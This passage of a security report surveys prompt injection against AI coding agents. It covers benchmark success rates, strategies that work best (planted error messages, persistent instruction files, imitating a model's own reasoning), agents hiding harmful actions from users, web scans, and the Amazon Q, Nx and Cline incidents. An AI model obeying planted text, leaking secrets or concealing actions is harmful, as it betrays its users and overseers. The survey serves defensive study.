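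A program can check whether a file changed or a secret reached a certain address, but it can't easily tell whether the agent misled its user, so researchers often have another language model judge that. The choice of method affects the measured success rate. In *INFUSE*, a model judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while a rule-based check of the same runs counted 15.4%.

Most of these tests begin with the injected text already planted where the agent is almost certain to read it. They measure how often the agent obeys text it has read, but not how often an attacker's text reaches an agent.

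### Attack success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The judge decides what counts as a success, but researchers must also choose what counts as an attempt, and that choice can change the rate more than the judge does.

The largest public test so far is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It provides enough detail to calculate several rates from the same data. Participants could try an attack on a model, read the response, revise the attack and try again before choosing which attacks to submit for judging.

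| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt, all models | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Each attack submitted for judging, all models | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Each scenario tried on Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 35.1% |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same competition. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A longer competition could only have raised the number of scenarios beaten. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted, which count as failures.

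### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 involved agents using other tools (such as those for an online shop or a smart home), and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. The organisers' main results exclude four scenarios from an opening round.

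The organisers built the coding scenarios from copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on records of real coding sessions. They put the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write. The harmful action always resembled the agent's ordinary work. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might add a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in later.

Participants also had to keep the attack hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues argue that people mostly read an agent's final message rather than the long record of its actions. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final message showed any sign of the attack.

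This requirement lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, giving an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second check in only 23.7% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the harmful action is a change to a file, a final message that reveals it gives the user a chance to reverse it. If the agent has sent someone a password, the message comes too late to prevent the leak, so the 2% rate is the relevant one.

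Every model failed some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate for attackers and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Across all the models, the rates by type of agent were:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The low coding figure doesn't show that coding agents are about twice as safe as other agents, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and the harmful actions differed between scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the figure may also be low because their realistic coding sessions resembled the material developers use to train models to be safe. If so, the models would also do better in real coding sessions than in the other scenarios, but the competition results don't establish whether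 this is true.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability. The organisers compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, larger models resisted attacks better.

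The organisers also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful were imitating the model's own reasoning, telling it to stop checking for safety, and offering rewards or threatening penalties. Each worked in 4.0% to 4.3% of attempts, not far above the overall 3.2%, so an attack's category does little to predict whether it will work. Some individual attacks were much more effective than their category as a whole. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

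#### How attacks transferred between models

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 53%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, obeyed 16%, far less than its predecessor.

Attacks that had succeeded against a resistant model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer uses therefore has good reason to develop the attack against the most resistant model available. Testing a new model with attacks collected from weak models will also make it look safer than it is.

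#### What the figures leave out

The participants had help that a real attacker would rarely get. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that screen a model's input or output. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

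That description overstates how well the models resist attack. The rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert could do better than the average even with less information. The competition also gave each attack only one turn to work, while a real attacker may be able to respond to what the agent does.

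Most of the models ran with "thinking" turned off, so they answered without first working through the problem at length. The exceptions were Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers often use coding agents with thinking on, which may help the agents resist injected text. When the organisers reran the successful attacks on Kimi K2 both ways, it obeyed 30% of them with thinking and 35% without, a small difference on one model.

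Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models came out best. Its role probably did not favour Claude, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and the checks were automatic. A more serious limit is that the 13 models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can try again, so even a 0.5% success rate gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At the 2.51% average for coding scenarios, that chance is about 92%.

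Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. All of the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios. If participants spread their attempts evenly over the scenarios, the 13 were equally vulnerable and the other 24 were completely safe, the success rate in the 13 would be about 1.4% per attempt. An attacker who made 100 attempts at one random scenario would then have about a 27% chance of success, instead of the 39% expected if attempts were independent, and more attempts could not raise that chance above about 35%.

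An attack that has worked once is worth keeping because it often works again. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

Attackers can also practise in private, since anyone can install Claude Code or Codex. They can try a few hundred attacks and send the victim only one that worked. If the victim's model and situation are similar enough, its chance of success is much closer to one in two than to one in 200. The victim would see no earlier failed attempts. But an attacker who has to practise on the victim's own agent risks discovery, and a vendor may change the model before the attack is ready.

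The 0.5% rate applies to deliberate attacks. Most bug reports don't contain one, so the rate is not an agent's chance of being hijacked each time it reads a bug report.

### Tests made for coding agents

The Arena tested models in simulated settings. Other researchers have tested the products that developers use, usually with far fewer attacks.

#### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot with their AIShellJack system. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer attacks, and put each in the kind of instruction file developers download and share. They then asked the agent to tidy up a project according to that file.

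Attacks succeeded between 41.1% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the editor, the model and the project. The researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking for approval, so the figures apply to unsupervised agents. They ran each test once and counted an attack as successful even if the agent carried out only part of it. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes were complete.

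The editor greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 76.8% of the time in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. These figures are for 2025 versions of both products and are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests also found that the surrounding software affects the success rate. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.4 during the same set-up task succeeded in 31.0% of runs in Codex and 17.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent.

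The two studies differ on whether the user's wording matters. Liu and colleagues tried 20 attacks with five different requests and saw little change. In *Beyond the Payload*, the success rate against Codex with GPT-5.4 ranged from 17.5% to 37.5%, depending on the wording of the set-up request. With roughly 40 runs for each wording, the gap is about eight runs, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

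#### AutoRedClaw

Li and colleagues used a language model to write attacks, along with the files and web pages each one needed, and assembled a benchmark of 330 cases from the results. In 30 of these, which they call standard cases, the planted text has to take effect in the same session. Codex with GPT-5.4 obeyed the planted text in seven of the 30 standard cases (23.3%), and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed it in five (16.7%).

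A gap of two cases is too small to justify preferring one product. The standard 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 12% to 41% for Codex and from 7% to 34% for Claude Code. Even a perfect score is weak evidence in a sample this small. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku resisted all 20 attempts in each condition, but the interval for the attack success rate still reached 16.1% in each.

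The other 300 cases concern text that persists in an agent's own files, such as its instruction file or its installed skills (packages of instructions and programs for particular jobs). Some test whether outside text can get the agent to save malicious content there. Others start with the content already saved and test whether the agent acts on it. Codex failed 65.0% of each kind, while Claude Code failed 26.7% of the first and 21.7% of the second. But Claude Code completed fewer of the users' tasks in these cases, 50.0% to 56.7% compared with 61.7% to 81.7% for Codex.

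In the standard cases, Codex was therefore nearly three times as likely to save an attacker's text as to obey it immediately. This is worrying because the agent rereads its instruction file in every session. Chu, who surveyed the research up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions. Li and colleagues fill part of that gap, but they test saving and acting in separate cases, so their results don't show how often one attack would succeed at both.

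They also kept an attack only if it had already worked on a test agent, the personal assistant OpenClaw running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 attempts at writing cases, about 20% of those that involved saving text had qualified. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks already known to work on at least one agent. Although every attack had worked on the test agent before, it saved the attacker's text in only 81.3% of cases on the finished benchmark.

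#### CARI

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker with more control, who runs a service that the victim is writing a program to use. Software teams often divide projects this way. When the victim's agent tries to repair a failing test, the service answers its requests with error messages that contain planted instructions. The researchers call this direct injection because a running program delivers the text, but it is indirect under NIST's definition.

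Researchers built a small to-do application in four programming languages and tested ten harmful actions on five models, running each combination 15 times. With mini-swe-agent, a simple agent made for research, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The rate was lower in commercial products, at 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

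Results for individual actions varied widely around those averages. Both products always obeyed instructions to collect the machine's network address and never obeyed instructions to change a file's permissions. But when the researchers reworded three attacks that the products had mostly or entirely resisted, the success rates rose to between 33.3% and 73.3%, so the refusals depended more on an attack's wording than on the action it requested.

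The 3,000 trials repeat ten attacks in one small application, so the 94.8% figure is a precise estimate for those ten attacks but only a rough guide to anything else.

In the study's most informative comparison, the researchers changed only the location of the planted text and made sure the agent read it every time.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
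| In a document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In a live error message answering the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent repairing a fault has good reason to follow a suggestion in an error message, and much less reason to follow a remark in a document. The results suggest that models use this kind of context to decide what to obey. This helps them in ordinary work, but it also helps an attacker who controls the service.

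#### Bug reports, and figures at second hand

The benchmark closest to Mira's situation is *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), by Singh, Yang and Chen. According to Fu and colleagues, it tests coding agents on malicious instructions planted in GitHub issues and related material for an agent to find. Fu and colleagues' own comparison of locations suggests that such instructions should work less often than those in a live error message, although an agent may give more weight to a bug report that the user has told it to act on than to a document it happens to read.

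Many of these rates are also quoted secondhand. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and reports attack success rates above 85% against current defences. According to their methods section, Maloyan and Namiot ran no replication experiments, so the rates come from the studies they cite.

Their summary of AIShellJack misreports how often different kinds of attack succeeded. They list stealing data as the most successful kind, at 84%, and establishing a lasting presence on the machine as the least successful, at 41%. In the original, stealing data was the least successful, at 55.6%, and establishing a lasting presence succeeded 62.7% of the time. The 84% and 41% figures come from comparisons between projects, editors and models.

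### Old benchmarks and developers' own figures

A fixed set of attacks quickly becomes less useful as a test because nobody updates the text as new models come out. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, which dates from 2024, neither model obeyed more than 1% of the attacks. On newly written attacks that tried to get OpenClaw to save malicious text, the same two models failed 64.7% and 62.0% of the time. A developer who reported only the AgentDojo result would give a very misleading impression, even though the result is accurate.

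AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Maloyan and Namiot cite an early example, in which Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections. They caution that this was the company's own benchmark and expect that independent attackers who adapted to the model would succeed more often. The figure is also too old to apply to current models.

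Comparing a system card's results with the Arena's requires knowing whether the attackers could adapt and which safeguards were on. Developers can test with adaptive attackers such as Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Dziemian and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of its use. A rate measured with filters running describes the product as customers receive it, while the Arena's rates describe the models alone. Filters can lower the product's rate without making the model any better at recognising an attack.

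### Why the results disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in enough of these tests to separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

| Source | Agent | What the attacks were | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo's tool-using agent | Fixed attacks from 2024 | 1% or less |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Simulated agents of three types | Every attempt in the competition | 1.0% |
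| Fu and colleagues | mini-swe-agent | Text in a document | 2.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code | Attacks that had worked before, same session | 16.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | Claude Code | Live error messages | 58.7% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenClaw | Attacks that had worked before, saving text for later | 62.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | mini-swe-agent | Live error messages | 95.8% |

Part of the difference comes from how researchers select attacks. The Arena's denominator includes all the attacks that 464 people tried, including the failures, while AutoRedClaw's benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on its test agent. When the Arena's organisers counted only attacks that had succeeded before, success rates rose about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

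A fivefold increase would raise a 1% rate only to 5%, far short of 96%. The location of the text has a larger effect. Moving identical text from a document to a live error message raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed it from 2.2% to 97.8%. The agent software also matters. In the Python version of the same test, replacing mini-swe-agent with Claude Code lowered the rate from 98.0% to 58.7%.

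The success rate also depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks on Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 5.6% of runs of the ordinary set-up task. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), where the attacker wanted the agent to replace the name of a real software package with an invented one, the same product and model failed on 31% to 59% of tasks. The attackers had first refined their text on another agent, which would have helped, but an unfamiliar package name also probably looks more like normal programming than most harmful actions do.

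Different definitions of success explain some of the remaining variation. The Arena counted an attack as successful only if the agent took a clearly harmful action and then concealed it. Fu and colleagues did not require concealment, and some of their ten actions, such as reporting a network address, might appear as requests in a legitimate error message. AIShellJack counted partial success and also removed every approval prompt.

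The most relevant figure therefore depends on who can write to the agent. For a project like Mira's, where strangers post reports, the closest matches are the Arena's coding scenarios and the standard cases in AutoRedClaw. The error-message results are more relevant to a company whose agents debug software against a supplier's live service. None of these tests will match a particular team's model, permissions and approval settings, but a team can test its own set-up. Gray Swan has released the Arena's testing software without most of the attacks, and Li and colleagues have released their code and benchmark.

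## Incidents, scans and surveys from real use

For the third year running, practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk in OWASP's list for language-model applications. But in the same document, published in early August 2026, OWASP noted that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Researchers can test how often an agent follows planted text, but it is much harder to find out how often people plant such text outside tests and what happens when they do.

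### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP based its earlier lists on expert judgement alone. For 2026 it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson. Automatic classifiers assigned a category to the 6,639 records that had enough detail. Invicti gives the same two figures. OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents in its own public summary.

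The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed widely.

Prompt injection stayed in first place, although its ranks in the vote and the data were about as far apart as they could be. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, with a weight of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the data, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which seems to have come second in both, would have averaged 2 and taken first place. OWASP therefore probably combined scores of some kind rather than ranks,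 and practitioners probably put prompt injection well ahead of everything else.

A vulnerability database can list a product flaw that nobody has ever used against a victim, so an entry isn't necessarily an incident. The databases can also miss attacks that never received a CVE number, such as those through GitHub's MCP server and Sentry. OWASP's collection is a reasonable sample of what people write down about AI security, but it isn't a count of attacks.

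By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation, OWASP's term for false or misleading output that looks credible, near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident record. According to Invicti, this was the widest gap on the list. The gap is not very surprising, because a model can produce a confident error without an attacker's help.

### OWASP's explanation and its rivals

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying that security teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible as a partial explanation. If a filter removes the planted text, or a sandbox stops the agent from sending out a password, there is no victim and little reason to file a report.

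The count would also be low if hardly anyone were attacking. Strong defence doesn't always keep incidents rare, since companies work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data and such leaks still rank high by incidents. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should be getting past the model, and only controls outside it could be limiting the damage. Some companies clearly lack those controls, since more than 100 agents acted on Tenet Security's false error reports.

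Even if OWASP is right, first place describes what would happen if teams relaxed their defences. Actual losses are small where those defences hold. The ranking may therefore be a good way to set priorities, but it is a poor basis for telling a developer how likely an attack is this year. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, similarly distinguishes what practitioners worry about, as recorded by the vote, from what has caused harm, as recorded by the incidents.

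There are at least three other explanations, which could all be partly true: attacks may be rare, they may succeed without anyone noticing, or people may file them under other names.

OWASP's figures could include many misclassified records. The classifiers had only what each record's author had written, and an author who never learned what the agent had read could not mention an injection. Another 1,075 records, 14% of the total, had too little detail to classify. Planted falsehoods are especially easy to misclassify. If a forged error log leads an agent to a wrong diagnosis, the developer sees a model that was confidently wrong, which fits naturally under "misinformation". Nobody has rechecked the records to count such cases.

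### Injected text on the public web

It is easier to investigate whether attacks are rare, because anyone can search public web pages for planted instructions. Four groups published results from such searches in early 2026.

| Source | What they searched | How they confirmed a find | Text aimed at coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, plus two smaller sources | Phrase search, then grouping and manual review | No separate category |
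| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Phrase search, then Google's Gemini model, then people | No figure |
| Unit 42 | Data collected by the security company Palo Alto Networks | Analysis of detected pages | Sorted by intent and technique, not by target |
| Sewani | Live websites flagged by the security company Forcepoint | An analyst's study of ten cases | One case in ten |

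Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino give the fullest account in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news articles about the subject contain the same phrases, so the researchers had to separate real instructions from quotations. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

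Searches of two other services, which index machines connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387 injections. These additional results can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched only for matching pages.

The count also depends heavily on the unit. One standard wording accounted for 1,262 injections, all on a single host, while another accounted for 1,023 spread over 1,018 hosts. The first is more common by number of injections, but not by number of people who decided to plant one.

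#### What the authors of the text wanted

The largest group of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 8,894, was meant to make an AI system produce rubbish or otherwise fail. Another group of 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 were meant to detect automated visitors, and 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 157, about 1%, were meant to get a damaging command executed, and 13 were meant to extract private information. An injection could belong to several groups.

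Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own sites, while visitors wrote 1.8%, in comments and forum posts. This matters when comparing the web with a bug tracker, because a stranger who writes to Mira's tracker is a visitor. Most of the injections resemble notices telling AI crawlers to keep out, and some resemble traps meant to harm those crawlers.

Google published its own scan in April and came to much the same view of who plants these injections. It found pranks, attempts to win favourable treatment from AI search tools, messages meant to keep AI agents away, a few attempts to steal data, and some to delete files on the reader's machine. Google thought the destructive attempts were unlikely to work, and attributed most of them to individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. It saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that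 security researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, takes a more serious view in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), concluding that criminals are actively using the technique. Of the attempts it detected, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, found a damaging command in only 1% of injections. However, the two groups used different samples and categories, and a security company's detections will naturally contain more hostile pages than an archive of the general web does.

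Unit 42 also graded its cases by the intent behind them, because it had little way to tell which ones worked. A crude joke that asks an AI to delete everything therefore gets the top grade, "critical", even if no current model would obey it.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that sold glasses using a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. Whoever wrote them stood to make money, so they are hard to dismiss as a joke. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text has fooled a working ad reviewer.

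#### The share aimed at coding agents

None of these searches yields a usable figure for coding agents. The closest evidence is in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), where Sewani describes ten injections from live websites. They include attempts to commit payment fraud, steal access keys and redirect visitors to another site. One contains an instruction to delete files, and Sewani links it to coding assistants and other agents that can run commands. Sewani writes that tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code could read it during research, but doesn't name any tool that did or any victim.

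Sewani selected the ten cases to illustrate a range of attacks, so one in ten is not an estimate of any wider rate. At least one of the websites is also in Unit 42's list, so adding the two reports together would count it twice.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 standard wordings made up 95% of all the injections in their collection. Sewani takes repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, but people also copy jokes and anti-crawler notices from one another. Google found that individual site owners wrote most of the hostile examples, which fits copying better.

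Khodayari and colleagues sorted what they found by target. The main targets were AI search tools and programs that collect web data, followed by customer-support, recruitment and general task-performing agents. Coding agents aren't listed as a class, but they could still be affected because they may read the same web pages when looking up an error message.

#### How much danger the text poses to a reader

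Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the text they had found would work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing it, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell the main article from the other text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

At this prevalence, an agent that read pages from the archive at random would encounter an injection about once in 124,000 pages. Even at 8% compliance, it would obey one about once in 1.5 million pages, and that injection would most likely be a request for nonsense. Stray injections are therefore a minor nuisance for an agent that browses widely.

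The calculation does not apply when an attacker chooses a specific victim. An attacker who wants to reach Mira's agent writes to her bug tracker instead of putting up a web page, because the chance that the agent reads the text there may be close to one. An instruction also looks less out of place in a bug report than in a page to be summarised.

#### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Sewani all began by searching for familiar phrases, such as those that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. This is the only practical way to search a billion pages, but it finds only injections that use familiar wording. The stranger's request for a green calendar contains no such phrase, and neither does a forged error log or a set-up guide like the one in 0DIN's demonstration. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 99% of the injections openly tried to replace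 the model's task, and at least part of that uniformity must come from the search terms.

The archive is also incomplete. Google notes that Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, which excludes most social media. It would exclude private repositories, company chat and error-monitoring accounts for the same reason, all of which a coding agent reads.

So the low numbers are good evidence that crude injections are rare on the open web and mostly not criminal, but weak evidence about deliberate attacks on developers. When Google repeated its scan on successive versions of the archive, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the percentage without the counts, so it could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication, partly because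 criminals can now use AI agents to automate the work.

### Incidents involving coding agents

A few attacks on developers became public because they involved software that thousands of people had installed. In some of them, the attacker broke in by other means and only then used the agent as a tool, though press accounts often group them all as AI attacks.

#### Amazon Q, July 2025

One version of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, is an extension for the editor VS Code. In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the extension's public source code, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The change contained a prompt directing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

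Amazon traced the break-in to an access token in its build system that had more permissions than it should have. According to its security bulletin, the added code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, and no customer systems were affected. Amazon withdrew the release and replaced it.

The attacker got in by exploiting a badly configured token, not by deceiving an agent, and could have planted ordinary malware the same way. This was a software supply chain compromise. Even if the code had run, it would be a doubtful example of indirect injection, because the assistant would have received the hostile prompt from its own software rather than from something it read during a task. According to Amazon, there was no confirmed harm.

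#### Nx, August 2025

In late August 2025, attackers stole a credential that let them publish packages for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, and used it to release altered versions. Installing one of these ran a program that searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what it found to public repositories under the victim's own GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets. Attackers later used stolen GitHub logins to make thousands of private repositories public.

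The malware also checked for AI command-line tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool and told it to look for valuable files. The malware was already running with the developer's rights and could have searched the disk itself, as malware has done for decades, but its use of an AI agent was new and made headlines. It put its instructions where the user's request would normally go, so even a perfect ability to ignore instructions in documents would not have prevented this misuse of the agent.

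The credential theft earlier in the attack did begin with text from a stranger. An automated script in Nx's repository executed the title of a pull request as a command. No language model was involved in this step, and programmers know how to fix this kind of flaw.

#### Cline, February 2026

The Cline case comes closest to the attack this report describes. Cline is a coding agent, and its developers used a separate Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start that agent by opening an issue. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a finding that text in an issue could get the agent to run commands. An attacker could then exploit a weakness in the project's build system to reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

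Cline's developers removed the issue-sorting agent soon after Khan published, but a publishing credential stayed valid. On 17 February someone used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant, on the user's machine. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times.

According to Khan, someone else found the test of the flaw and used it against Cline before publication. If so, planted text deceived an agent and led to an unauthorised release that reached thousands of machines. The attack also depended on two ordinary failings: a build system that let a low-privilege job influence a more powerful one, and a credential that nobody had properly cancelled. Fixing either would have prevented the release, even if the agent still followed instructions from strangers.

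The attack got far but did little confirmed harm. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though a powerful one to have running without the machine owner's knowledge. The download count also probably overstates how many people were affected. But the attacker could have used the same access to deliver a program like the one in the Nx packages.

The label each case gets in an incident database depends on who files it. All three fit OWASP's supply-chain category, and an analyst who had to choose one label could reasonably choose that for each. Cline, the only case in which an injection was the decisive early step, would then not be counted as prompt injection.

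### Successes that leave no record

All three cases came to light because the attackers published hostile code in a public repository or package, where outsiders could examine it. An attacker who uses a planted bug report to copy one company's access keys leaves outsiders no such code to examine.

To recognise such a theft as an injection, the company would have to discover that the keys were stolen, connect the theft to a particular agent's session, and still have the text the agent read. The text may be gone by then, because whoever can edit a web page or an issue can also remove the instructions afterwards. Without it, investigators can see that a developer's account read some files and sent some data, using permissions the developer really had. They might instead suspect malware, a stolen password or the developer.

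Tenet's experiment gives some idea of how much could go unnoticed. Its researchers knew which error reports were false because they had written them, and they knew when an agent obeyed because the program it ran notified them. The organisations that received the reports had neither piece of information, so if a criminal had sent the same reports, only the criminal would have had evidence that the attack worked.

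A failed attack is even less likely to reach an incident database. An agent that ignores a planted request finishes its work, and the developer may never learn that the request was there. Neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts is known, so nobody can calculate a real-world success rate. Web scans count only some of the planted texts, most of them not the relevant kind, and don't show which agents read them. Incident databases record harm that somebody noticed and understood.

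Both would miss smaller harms. Suppose Mira merges the green calendar without reading the change. A few users complain about the colour, she assumes the agent made a poor choice, and she changes it back to blue.

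## Trials of detectors that screen what the agent reads

A detector could have checked the report in Mira's bug tracker before the agent acted on it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defence to deploy, because a team can add one without changing the agent or the model. Many are free to download. In recent trials, though, good scores on public benchmarks did not reliably predict how well detectors would perform inside an agent.

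### Five kinds of detector

| Kind | What it examines | When it runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Wording and unusual characters | On each file or tool output | Very little |
| Text classifier | The text of a tool output | Before the text enters the context | One pass through a small model |
| Reviewer model | The text, often together with the user's request | Before the text enters the context, or after a cheaper detector flags it | About a second |
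| Activation probe | The agent model's internal activations | After the model reads the text, before it acts | Almost none |
| Scanner for tool descriptions and skills | Descriptions, instructions and programs | Before the agent uses them | None during the session |

Pattern rules find only the wording that their authors thought of. A text classifier is a small model trained on examples labelled harmless or malicious. It scores each text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

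A reviewer model is a general language model that is given the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output is meant to make the assistant do something else. Because it sees the request, it could take into account that Mira asked only for a leap-day fix. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that such a check takes about a second, which would add minutes when an agent reads hundreds of outputs.

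Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe takes one such list, h, and computes w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. A high result means the model has probably just read an injection. The probe adds little computation because the model computes h anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as the main reason for using probes to detect misuse. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out, so a team that rents a closed model can't add its own.

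These detectors protect only the channels where they are installed. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, note that a filter on the user's requests does not screen text in a repository or a tool's output, and that each additional checkpoint often adds delay and cost. Microsoft's Azure DevOps server had a similar gap when it marked wiki pages as outside text but not pull request descriptions.

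### Why code is a hard setting

Software projects contain many legitimate instructions, such as README steps for installing packages and running commands, warnings in comments not to change the next line, and suggested fixes in some error messages. A detector that flagged every instruction would flag much of what a coding agent needs to read.

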